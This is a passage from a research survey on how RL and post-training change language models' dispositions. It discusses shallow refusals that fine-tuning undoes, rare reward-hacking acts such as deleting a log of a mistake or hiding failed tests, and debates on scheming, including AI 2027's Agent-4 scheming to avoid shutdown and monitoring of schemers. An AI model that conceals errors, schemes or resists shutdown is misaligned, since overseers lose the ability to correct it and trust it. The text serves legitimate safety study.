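Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the safety of a whole response can depend on such words. They gave models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then made each model start with a refusal and let it continue freely:

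| Model | Harmful responses with no set opening | Harmful responses after "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, assistant | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B, assistant | 2.1% | 0% |

The base models could already continue a refusal once it was started, so safety training could succeed just by making them start one. On harmful answers, the KL divergence between assistant and base model was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the assistants' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to more than 50%.

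Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write examples for SFT almost never write a response that starts to give harmful instructions and then refuses. In RLHF, the model learns from its own responses, and once these reliably open with a refusal, almost none show what the model would do after a harmful opening. So on-policy sampling, which helps keep a model close to its starting point, also leaves bad behavior in place in contexts that the model's own responses no longer reach.

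Assistants may recognize that a response is harmful but fail to stop it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognizing harmful content grow stronger as a harmful response continues. It detects these signs by inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn.

Developers can also make safety training reach later tokens in a response. Qi and colleagues trained a model on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more robust to several common attacks. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much overall as standard DPO did, and 2.7 times as much at positions 20 to 100. Shallow safety therefore results from particular training recipes and is not inherent to post-training.

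### Long reasoning from a thousand solutions

In 2025, two teams applied LIMA's approach to reasoning. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 difficult mathematics problems with detailed solutions. The model's score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500. Training on either of two datasets with at least 100,000 examples worked less well.

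Ye and colleagues argue that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and needed only a few demonstrations of how to use it. To test this, they used the same 817 examples to train Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same size and architecture but had poorer mathematical data in its pretraining. It reached only 10% on AIME 2024.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same starting model as LIMO on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. The trained model beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Adding "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop made it think for longer and raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, forcing "Wait" into a base model's answers lowered accuracy, so the *s1* model may have learned how to use the extra time from the 1,000 traces.

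*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the s1 result that the ability to reason is latent in pretrained weights. The evidence is weaker than it looks. Both s1 and LIMO started from an already post-trained assistant. Some of LIMO's solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with large-scale RL. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), s1's traces came from Google's Gemini, and a later version used traces from DeepSeek-R1.

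A side experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests that the teacher contributed a lot. They trained the same Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 500 past AIME problems, without the elaborate filtering used to select LIMO's 817 examples. The model scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, not far below LIMO. It learned to copy R1's way of reasoning with little training, but DeepSeek had needed a great deal of RL to produce it.

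A few examples can also contain a lot of information. If LIMO's solutions average 5,000 tokens, they total about 4 million tokens, which at 1 bit per token is about 4 million bits. The rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

Later, *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy kept improving beyond 1,000 examples, roughly with the logarithm of their number, and that careful selection made little difference. Models trained on small sets were also unstable when a problem required long exploration. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) had already shown that the content of the examples also matters. Training on 1,000 mathematics examples produced much better results on GSM8K than training on LIMA's 1,000 general ones, which would be surprising if post-training taught only a conversational format.

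### How little is superficial?

These disputes are hard to settle because the original hypothesis doesn't specify how much a model may learn in post-training before the change stops being superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring it in bits. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

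$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{length}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small adapter. The hypothesis then becomes that many tasks need a very long program from scratch but only a short one with a pretrained model.

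Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Without any such program, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought OLMo 3 32B to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%. The smaller SmolLM3's accuracy on GSM8K leveled off only at 6.2 gigabytes.

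The same kind of training can therefore look superficial at one target score and substantial at a higher one. Critics had pointed out that a few examples don't bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the target score to answer them, since the last few points may need far more information than the first fifty, but they decline to choose a cutoff.

Before post-training, OLMo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made almost no difference. On this account, post-training makes hard-to-reach abilities easy to reach. However, the post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems, which may explain part of the effect.

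The measure doesn't count the work of finding the program, and a short program may take millions of attempts to discover. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the results don't show how short a program could be and still change a disposition.

### Selecting a character

The persona selection model applies a similar idea to dispositions. Marks and colleagues call the character that post-training refines "the Assistant". They expect this character to come from pretraining partly because of what they call "post-training as elicitation". A base model has read both good and bad code and can write either, so post-training mostly has to make good code more likely. The less a model learns from scratch in post-training, the more its behavior should come from the characters it already knew.

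They also think training can reuse a character more easily than it can build a new kind of agent. A base model can already represent people with many different goals and beliefs. Developers reward assistants for conduct that a helpful, knowledgeable person might show, so adapting an existing character fits the training data well.

A stricter version of this view is that fine-tuning only conditions the pretrained model. Each training response is evidence about who is speaking, and the model gives more weight to the kinds of speaker who would have written it. This resembles Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of the KL penalty. If the stricter version were exactly right, the fine-tuned model would still only predict text, with an updated estimate of who the Assistant is.

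Marks and colleagues consider that version too strong, though some evidence points toward it. Outside the chat format, assistants often behave like base models. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without that format, the model continued it as if it were part of a programming notebook, adding the file's metadata. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model's internal features also usually work on the assistant made from it. In one study they cite, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model.

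The features specific to post-trained models could still be important despite their small share. They often relate to refusals, false information and questions about the model's emotions, which are close to what safety tests measure.

A coin-flip experiment is harder to reconcile with pure conditioning. In a prompt written as the user's side of a conversation, the user said they would ask a harmless question about dice if a coin came up heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to predict the result, and continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

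The Assistant's character should not affect how a user's coin lands, so post-training had changed the model's predictions beyond the Assistant's own dialogue. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, or that the model itself may have acquired preferences, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence on abilities is also mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning.

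They also describe how a thin layer could mislead people without any character being dishonest. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Bob whenever the Olympics come up and Alice otherwise. Bob tells the truth as he knows it, but the system as a whole deceives the user. Studying either character alone would not reveal the deception.

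Marks and colleagues expect the elicitation argument to weaken as developers scale up post-training, because more training gives a model more chances to develop goals that don't belong to any character. They had not noticed the persona model becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they present this as an impression, not a measurement.

### Following traits through training

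Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested part of this account directly in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They prompted a model to act out a trait and then its opposite, and subtracted the model's average internal activity when acting out the opposite from its average when acting out the trait. The difference is a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activity. Adding it while the model writes makes the trait more pronounced.

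Researchers extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor from 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from base checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 would mean the same direction.

During post-training, SFT weakened only the impolite vector. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened mainly during DPO, and the final RLVR stage had little further effect. In Apertus 8B, a multilingual model trained on different data, vectors from early in pretraining also steered the assistant. The main exception was evil, for which vectors from the first 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect.

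Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it. But that strength is part of a model's disposition, since a model that almost never acts maliciously and one that often does could share the same vector for evil. The small effect of RLVR also comes from OLMo 3's conversational version, so it doesn't show what heavier reasoning training would do.

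OLMo 3's developers also released a reasoning version and a version trained with RL directly from the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, including these two, and argues that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. If so, RL could change a model's behavior while preserving the representation that the behavior depends on.

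### Why a thin layer is easy to lose

Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can quickly undo a model's safety training. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens, where safety training had also had the most effect.

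Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation, which they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data. When further training disturbs the model, their theory predicts that its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1\approx|D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

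Here $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the change in KL divergence between the model and that data. The paper compares this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens for pretraining and 1 billion for assistant training, the fit to the assistant data would change 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The theory treats all the data as one mixture, but in practice developers train on the datasets in sequence and at different learning rates.

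To test the idea, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training lost their safety faster at first, then more slowly. The researchers found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

They interpret the fast decline as a return toward the pretrained distribution. But the unsafe examples also taught unsafe behavior directly, so the decline may partly reflect new learning rather than reversion. All these experiments used SFT on models with at most 13 billion parameters, and none used RL.

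RL could still have a similar effect. Training on mathematics or code doesn't reward a model for keeping its refusals, and rewarding it for completing tasks may make it refuse less. If refusals depend on the first few tokens, training a model to open every response with a chain of thought might also weaken them, even if no training problem involved a harmful request. Qi and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, so this remains a conjecture.

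The invented phishing example from earlier shows why closeness to the base model doesn't protect against the loss of refusals. The base model refuses 5% of the time, the assistant 95% and the reasoning model 15%. Counting only the choice between refusing and complying, the assistant is 2.65 nats from the base model and the reasoning model is 0.07 nats away. RL has brought the model closer to its base by removing the disposition to refuse that safety researchers had measured in the assistant.

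RL can also strengthen safety when developers reward it. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that the benefits of SFT on safety examples varied greatly between datasets, and that this training often reduced reasoning ability. RL aimed at safety balanced safety and reasoning better.

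## If the update is small, must the change in dispositions be small?

A small update can change dispositions a lot, because a model can stay very close to its starting point on average while behaving completely differently in the few situations where a disposition matters. But something in training has to cause such a change, and researchers disagree about whether RL does. Some think human-like habits of reasoning will persist unless developers start using very different rewards. Others expect more RL to weaken the decency that models learned from people.

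### A complete change on one prompt in 10,000

Suppose the starting model got its dispositions from human text and RL hardly moves it on average. Now take a harmful act, such as deleting the log of a serious mistake. The opportunity arises on one prompt in 10,000, and on those prompts the starting model deletes the log once in a million responses. After RL, it does so every time. On all other prompts the two models are identical. The KL divergence is then

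$$\ln 1{,}000{,}000\approx 13.8\ \text{nats on those prompts, and}\quad \frac{13.8}{10{,}000}\approx 0.0014\ \text{nats on average}$$

The harmless opening phrase in the earlier example adds 6.9 nats of KL to every response. By average KL, adopting that phrase moves a model 5,000 times as far as learning to destroy evidence does.

The average KL is also small when measured in the other direction, using samples from the starting model. If the trained model deletes the log 99.9% of the time, this KL is 6.9 nats on the relevant prompts but only 0.0007 nats averaged over all prompts. Behavioral tests on random prompts would probably miss the change too. A set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including no relevant ones, and an evaluator would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one.

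A typical KL penalty would not prevent the change either. At β = 0.01, the penalty for 13.8 nats is 0.14 points of reward. If deleting the log raised the reward on those prompts by 0.2 points, the best policy would delete it 99.8% of the time.

Similar arithmetic applies to rare acts on a single prompt. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a model whose behavior is unchanged except that the probability of one act rises from $q$ to $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is small but much larger than $q$, the KL is roughly $\alpha\ln(\alpha/q)$. Raising the probability from one in a million to one in a thousand therefore takes only about 0.007 nats. A service that answers a million such requests a day would then produce the act about 1,000 times a day instead of once.

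Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can earn arbitrarily high average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero, if extremely high rewards are common enough under the starting model. When those rewards come from errors in the reward model, the policy may be no better than the starting model at what the developers care about. However, the theorem doesn't apply to pass-or-fail rewards, which have a maximum, and the reward models they tested did not seem to produce such extremes. If a policy had used the highest-scoring text they could find for 1% of its responses, its KL would have risen by 13.35 nats and its average reward by less than 0.03.

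Cohen and colleagues base their warning about unfamiliar situations on a theorem about an ideal predictor, which weighs every computable explanation of how people act and favors simple ones. For any explanation that fits the record so far, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts whatever earns nearly the maximum reward. If specifying the variant takes 50 extra bits, the predictor must give it at least $2^{-50}$ times the original's weight. Past data can't reduce that ratio, because both explanations have made the same predictions so far.

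An RL agent could therefore act normally until the event and then pursue reward, with a KL divergence of about 50 bits, or 35 nats, over its whole lifetime. More human data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues still consider KL better than other measures, such as total variation distance, which they say would fail even with a perfect imitation of trusted people.

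### What would cause such a change?

A small KL divergence allows a targeted change, but the best reply to the log-deletion example is that RL would almost never produce one directly. Suppose training consists of ten million attempts on the same mix of prompts. About 1,000 of them would offer a chance to delete a log, and the probability that the model deletes one in any of them is about one in 1,000. RL can't reinforce an act that never occurs, and if the situation never comes up in training, RL puts no direct pressure on how the model behaves in it.

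The change would then have to spread from other prompts, and here optimists can point to evidence that RL mostly reuses what a network already has. Venhoff and colleagues found this even among 32B models, where their steering method worked better for an RL-trained model than for two whose training had included SFT. Rojas Nunez and colleagues tracked the attention heads that a model originally relied on. Under SFT, the model kept fewer of these heads after each pass through the data, while under RL the number fell at first and then recovered.

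Reusing pretrained tendencies makes RL less likely to build an isolated habit of destroying evidence, but it also gives such a habit a way to spread. A base model has read about many cover-ups. RL on coding tasks that rewards the model for hiding failed tests may strengthen a general tendency to conceal mistakes, which could then appear in situations that never occurred in training. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes behavior broadly, shows that this can happen. Researchers would have a better chance of catching such a general tendency than an isolated habit, though, because the model would also hide failures on the training tasks.

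A small update could also make a model easier to monitor, even if its goals have changed. In an online discussion of RLHF, one commenter argued that if training teaches a model nothing new, a developer can turn another copy of the pretrained model into an equally competent monitor. Another replied that equal knowledge doesn't guarantee detection, because a scheming model can spread a plan over many steps that each look innocent, and producing a harmful action may be easier than recognizing one.

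### Why don't reasoning models scheme more?

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a post by an AI safety researcher, applies this kind of argument to scheming, in which a model performs well in training to protect its own long-term goals. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have the necessary abilities. It can plan, knows a great deal about AI training, reasons at length and sometimes hacks its rewards. Yet according to the post, current reasoning models show no scheming in their chains of thought in ordinary training environments, and neither does DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose chain of thought was under no pressure to look harmless.

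The post attributes this partly to the human text that models learn from. People who work hard on a math problem are rarely doing so as part of a secret plan, so a model trained on their writing is unlikely to reason that way. The same weights also produce the model's short answers and its long chains of thought, so a model that is benign in one will tend to be benign in the other unless training makes the two differ.

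A few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn a base model into a reasoning model, which the author treats as a measure of how much RL teaches, but learning to try hard and use existing knowledge would take at most a few kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1 was probably trying as hard as it could after ten of its roughly 10,000 training steps, and spent the rest learning which mathematical strategies work. Scheming would have helped little with learning those strategies. A model also can't easily work out how its answers will be graded, so training a character that tries in the right way is more efficient than training one that reasons about the training process.

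These considerations lowered the author's estimate of the chance of scheming in the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold, from about 25% to about 15%. The author still considers 15% high and supports a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The estimate doesn't cover vastly superhuman systems or training with rewards that favor reasoning about the developers' weaknesses.

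The argument depends more on the starting model and the rewards than on the size of the update. The author concedes that the megabytes of supervision the post attributes to RL would be enough to produce a human-like schemer. The author also thinks that if a model already began its chain of thought with a short passage of scheming, there is a 75% chance that as much RL as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had would not remove the scheming. If that is right, a small update preserves bad dispositions as well as good ones.

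In the comments, a researcher who had studied OpenAI's models disputed the evidence. A model from late in one of the company's RL runs did reason at length, in many environments, about what the reward might be. The researcher thought that DeepSeek-R1 doesn't scheme because it has no hidden long-term goals, but that developers might create such goals once they train models on longer tasks.

The author replied that those environments contained cues pointing toward rule-breaking, and narrowed the original claim to ordinary training environments. The researcher objected that OpenAI would have used the same environments for alignment training, so reasoning about reward in them should count. They did not settle how closely such reasoning relates to scheming. The author thought the reasoning showed a strong desire to complete the task, but not the systematic thinking about developers and training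 that a schemer would need.

### Byrnes: a small amount of RL can still be a bad sign

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of possible future brain-like AI, accepts much of the evidence that RL changes models little and draws a more worrying conclusion from it. In a July 2026 essay, he argued that language models still get most of their capability from imitation, meaning pretraining and SFT, and that RL contributes far less.

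Part of his case is the information argument, that RLVR might supply only 0.01% of the information even if it used half of all training compute. He also cites the pass@k results, power sampling, Venhoff and colleagues' work, and a study in which random changes to a model's weights, combined with majority voting, gave results comparable to RL. He warns that these studies used open models and are already old. But AI companies still pay for examples for models to imitate, which suggests they don't find RL sufficient.

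Byrnes also treats legible chains of thought as evidence that RL has not transformed these models. Models learn to produce readable reasoning by imitating human text, and an outcome reward usually does nothing to keep it readable. If RL had transformed the models, he would expect their reasoning to have drifted toward something like random tokens. It has become odd in places, but most of it is still recognizable language.

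A commenter objected that readable text reveals little about the computation behind it. For example, a mathematician may reach an insight through unnamed images and hunches, then write it up in familiar terms. Byrnes agreed that a model's reasoning could stay readable while it acquired some new concepts, but not while RL transformed it completely. He compared such a transformation to a teenager becoming an expert in number theory over several years. Her later notes would baffle her younger self, even where they used ordinary words.

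Byrnes still does not conclude that RL is safe, because he thinks it inherently reinforces the ruthless pursuit of a high score by any available means. Imitation instead gives a model the human range of conduct, which includes plenty of bad behavior but much less of this constant ruthlessness. His example is Sydney, the 2023 Bing chatbot, which by his account had no RL and was badly misaligned, but in a recognizably human way.

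In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), Byrnes described how RLHF and RLVR combine. He divides a base model's behavior into three parts: lasting niceness, ruthlessness (including niceness that turns to betrayal given the opportunity), and incoherent or grumpy behavior. RLHF, he argues, removes most of the incoherent part but leaves the ratio of real to treacherous niceness unchanged, because the two look the same. RLVR then selects for success, which increases the ruthless part at the expense of the rest.

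The essay describes this as dilution, and Byrnes doesn't claim to know how fast it happens. But he thinks that if models still get most of their ability from imitation, and comparatively little RL has already caused obvious problems, that is a bad sign for a future with much more RL.

How bad a sign this is depends on what caused the problems. If models cheat because faulty checkers reward cheating, better checkers could reduce it even as developers use more RL. Byrnes describes a tradeoff in which developers make models more competent but also more ruthless. He expects developers to reduce the ruthlessness that comes with each gain in competence by fixing training environments, but doesn't know whether they can eliminate it. If selecting for success is itself the cause, better checkers may remove only the kinds of cheating that developers can detect.

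### How much of a goal comes from pretraining?

One commenter on Byrnes's essay objected to counting bits at all. The commenter argued that most of the bits from pretraining encode facts irrelevant to alignment, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, while goals and dispositions matter far more and may take very few bits. For comparison, the commenter said they could write a complete RL training program in 500 lines of Python.

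Byrnes broadly agreed but did not accept that pretraining is irrelevant to goals. A base model may predict that "I'm cold" will be followed by a plan to put on a coat. That prediction isn't yet a goal, but it can lead the model to act once the model can use tools. The resulting goal-seeking still comes from human text.

The commenter also pointed out that nobody has a reasonable bound on how quickly RL dilutes the niceness from SFT and RLHF. Byrnes said he couldn't derive one from first principles, though there was now some empirical data. The commenter thought heavy RL could produce either a ruthless agent with a few leftover human habits or an eager, human-like one with ruthless instincts that it would reject on reflection. Byrnes called this a very reasonable view overall. By then, they disagreed little about the size of the update and mainly about the rate of dilution, which can't be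 determined from information counts.

### When agency training comes to dominate

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, expects RL to change models much more as developers scale it up. Commenting on the persona selection model, which explains an assistant's behavior as that of a character learned in pretraining, he asked what would happen once agency training (RL on long, practical tasks) used more compute than pretraining. He pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write about a fictional company's models.

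In the scenario, the pretrained model is harmless and can simulate many kinds of author. Alignment training gives it a stable identity as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and this works. Agency training then distorts that identity in several ways:

- **Concepts shift.** A convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as dishonest.
- **Priorities change.** The model comes to accept lying when a task requires it.
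- **Means become ends.** The model first gathers information and resources in order to help people. Working out that justification every time takes effort, so training gradually removes it, and the model pursues them for their own sake.

Agent-3, the model at this stage, is honest only about things that its training can verify, but it doesn't plot against the company. Much more training makes the original identity unrecognizable in its successor, Agent-4. Copies of Agent-4 share the goals of continuing AI research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown, and they are willing to scheme to achieve them. The scenario presents this as one specific guess about a very uncertain question. Both models also have an internal memory that people can't read, so human language constrains their reasoning less than in a model that thinks in text.

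In the discussion of Kokotajlo's comment, someone asked whether Agent-4's goals belong to the assistant character or to something new. Kokotajlo said the character is the same throughout but comes to resemble no persona in the pretraining text. He agreed with a comparison to mammals' forelimbs, which share an origin but now look very different. So a model that developed from a human-like character won't necessarily still act like one.

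The final goals could also depend on context. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, lists competing possibilities, including the goals in the developers' written rules, a distorted version of those rules, reward itself, and goals shaped by pretraining. A model could combine these, following one goal under some conditions and another otherwise. If the other conditions were rare, the model would fit the log-deletion example, because its average behavior would be almost normal while its conduct in the rare cases that matter would be entirely different.

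*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that the effect of RL changes at some threshold. Under weak RL, a model may become more careful or polite because training selects a character who already had those traits. Under strong RL, the post argues, this persona explanation fails completely, because training favors whatever strategy earns reward, whether or not any human-like character would use it. As evidence, the post says that enough RL can make chains of thought less readable and less faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

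That evidence is weaker than it looks, because when a reward ignores wording, the wording can drift without any change in the model's goals. The post also leaves open where weak RL ends and how to measure the transition. Without an independent measure, anyone could explain a model that still behaves like a persona by saying its RL was not yet strong.

A LessWrong commenter suggested how RL could make a model less human-like. If a model's reasoning varies in quality, and its best attempts are better than almost anything people have written, then the parts of the network that predict human writing would be more active on the weaker attempts, which resemble more of the training text. Reinforcing the best attempts would therefore weaken those parts relative to newer ones. Another commenter replied that RL would also strengthen human traits such as focus, and that developers could alternate it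 with training on character. Neither commenter supported their claims with an experiment.

### What each view predicts as RL grows

| View | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* | Reasoning stays mostly human-like and benign unless rewards start to favor scheming | Scheming on ordinary tasks with today's kinds of reward |
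| Byrnes | More RL dilutes human decency, at a rate that depends partly on the training environments | Much more RL with no increase in ruthless conduct |
| *AI 2027* | Agency training bends the assistant's values, then replaces them | Heavily trained agents that stay honest where nobody can check during training |
| *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* | Persona explanations work under weak RL and fail under strong RL | Persona explanations that keep predicting conduct under the heaviest RL |

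The scheming post takes the most optimistic of these views, but it also expresses uncertainty about how long human-like reasoning will last. It gives an 80% chance that, in all current models, people could rewrite the reasoning in plain language every thousand steps or so without much loss of performance. It gives a 50% chance that this will be true of the first system able to speed up safety research tenfold.

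The views also differ on how far developers can extrapolate from earlier models. If RL dilutes decency gradually, the rate of misconduct in successive models gives some warning about later ones. If persona explanations fail at a threshold, a series of well-behaved models could end with one that behaves very differently after only more of the same training.

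## Do recent training runs still keep models close to their starting point?

In most published recipes for reasoning models, developers no longer try to keep the model close to its starting point. Many have dropped the KL penalty, and several of those who kept it measure distance from a recent checkpoint (a saved copy of the model in training) rather than the original model, so the total distance can keep growing. RL runs have also become longer, and the starting model has often already been trained on the output of earlier RL-trained models. These changes don't necessarily mean that recent models have moved far, because training on their own responses at a low learning rate still keeps each step small. But developers rarely publish the measurements that would show the total distance.

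### Why developers dropped the KL penalty

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with β = 0.001, so one point of reward offset 1,000 nats of KL divergence. *Euston* (2026), which describes a project to make a model less sycophantic about mathematics, uses the same value and calls it low.

DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the 10,400-step run used 26 references. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a model trained for thousands of steps can diverge significantly from its first reference, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

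Other teams soon removed the penalty altogether. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, describes tests by the Open-Reasoner-Zero team suggesting that large-scale RL may not need the penalty, which can significantly restrict how long responses grow. DAPO's developers reasoned that a model learning to write long chains of thought will diverge from its initial version anyway. Mistral gave a similar reason for leaving the penalty out of Magistral's training, and added that keeping a copy of the reference model wasn't worth the compute. These remarks count against the claim that RL leaves a model close to its starting point, but they don't show how far the models moved.

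The paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO, gives a different reason for dropping the penalty. A reward model becomes unreliable when responses no longer resemble those it was trained on, but a rule-based answer checker doesn't have this problem. The paper therefore argues that there is less need to keep the model close to its starting point. Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation.

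The Skywork-OR1 team trained without a KL penalty because they wanted the model to move further from its starting point. In their test on a distilled 7B model, the penalty soon pulled the KL divergence from the reference model toward zero, and the AIME 2024 score stopped improving much.

Small teams can have practical reasons to drop the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports that two H100 GPUs didn't have enough memory for both the model being trained and the reference model. *R³L* (2026) notes that dropping the penalty also avoids running every response through a second model, though generating the responses takes most of the time.

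Some projects, such as Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept the penalty and also reported substantial improvements. But by May 2026, *Mellum 2* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026), a report on a coding model from the software company JetBrains, described recent large open RL systems as having converged on leaving it out. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) also left it out of its recipe, ScaleRL. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a notable exception, with a weak penalty in the first stage of training a trillion-parameter model.

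| Recipe | Date | β | Reference policy | Length of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps | 10,400 steps |
| DAPO, Dr. GRPO, Magistral | March to June 2025 | No penalty | None | Varies |
| ProRL | 2025 | 0.0001 | Replaced when progress stalled | Eight consecutive runs, about 16,000 GPU-hours |
| ScaleRL, 8B model | October 2025 | No penalty | None | 7,400 steps, 100,000 GPU-hours |
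| Mellum 2 | May 2026 | No penalty | None | 500 steps for the assistant, 100 for the reasoning model |
| Ring-Zero | July 2026 | 0.0001 in the first stage, then no penalty | Replaced every 400 steps in the first stage | More than 2,800 steps in the first stage |

Models trained without a penalty can lose earlier skills when a developer trains them on one subject after another. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that went through RL on mathematics and then on chat. Without a penalty during the chat training, their chat scores rose strongly, but they became much worse at mathematics.

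### Penalties that prevent collapse

Tang and colleagues kept a penalty because training collapsed without it. They showed this on a 104-billion-parameter model because repeating such tests on the trillion-parameter model would have taken too much computing power.

The collapse began with a numerical problem. Large RL systems use one program to generate responses and another to compute the updates. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. The training method relies on the ratio of these probabilities and worsens the mismatch by strongly amplifying unlikely tokens. Without the penalty, the gap between the two programs grew without limit, the model's answers lost their variety, and the reward crashed. The gap stayed small and the reward rose steadily when training included the penalty.

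The penalty was as weak as ProRL's, so it could stabilize training without keeping the model close to its base. Tang and colleagues removed it after the first stage because they thought it would restrict exploration unnecessarily. By then, they had shrunk the numerical gap by fine-tuning the base model on the RL model's solutions.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models by RL from scratch in its controlled experiments, so there is no pretrained model to stay close to. It instead penalizes distance from the copy of the model that generated the current batch, with β = 0.04. Without this penalty, GRPO's error rose during training when the reward came only at the end of a task.

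Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested whether a penalty could prevent a slower kind of failure. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its AIME 2024 score was about to decline, even though its training reward was still rising, then continued training with that checkpoint as the reference. Penalties with β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline. At β = 1 the score held steady, but the model stopped improving.

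When Huang and colleagues used the original base model as the reference, performance quickly got worse. A penalty that pulls a model back toward its base can undo what it learned through RL, so developers have a practical reason to prefer a recent version of the model as the reference.

Their measurements also show that a model can lose variety even when the penalty keeps the divergence it targets low. Raising the penalty's weight, β, sharply reduced the KL divergence measured on the trained model's own samples, the quantity it penalizes. The divergence measured on the reference's samples fell much less, because the model could still stop producing many of the reference's solutions. Huang and colleagues got better results by adding a correct answer from the reference to each group of responses, so that training continued to include solutions the model might otherwise lose.

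### Why a moving reference doesn't limit the total distance

A penalty against a recent checkpoint limits how fast a model moves but not how far it moves in total, because the penalty resets with each new reference. Suppose a behavior appears in one response in 100 million, and its probability doubles every 400 steps. After 10,400 steps, the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, it would appear in 67% of responses.

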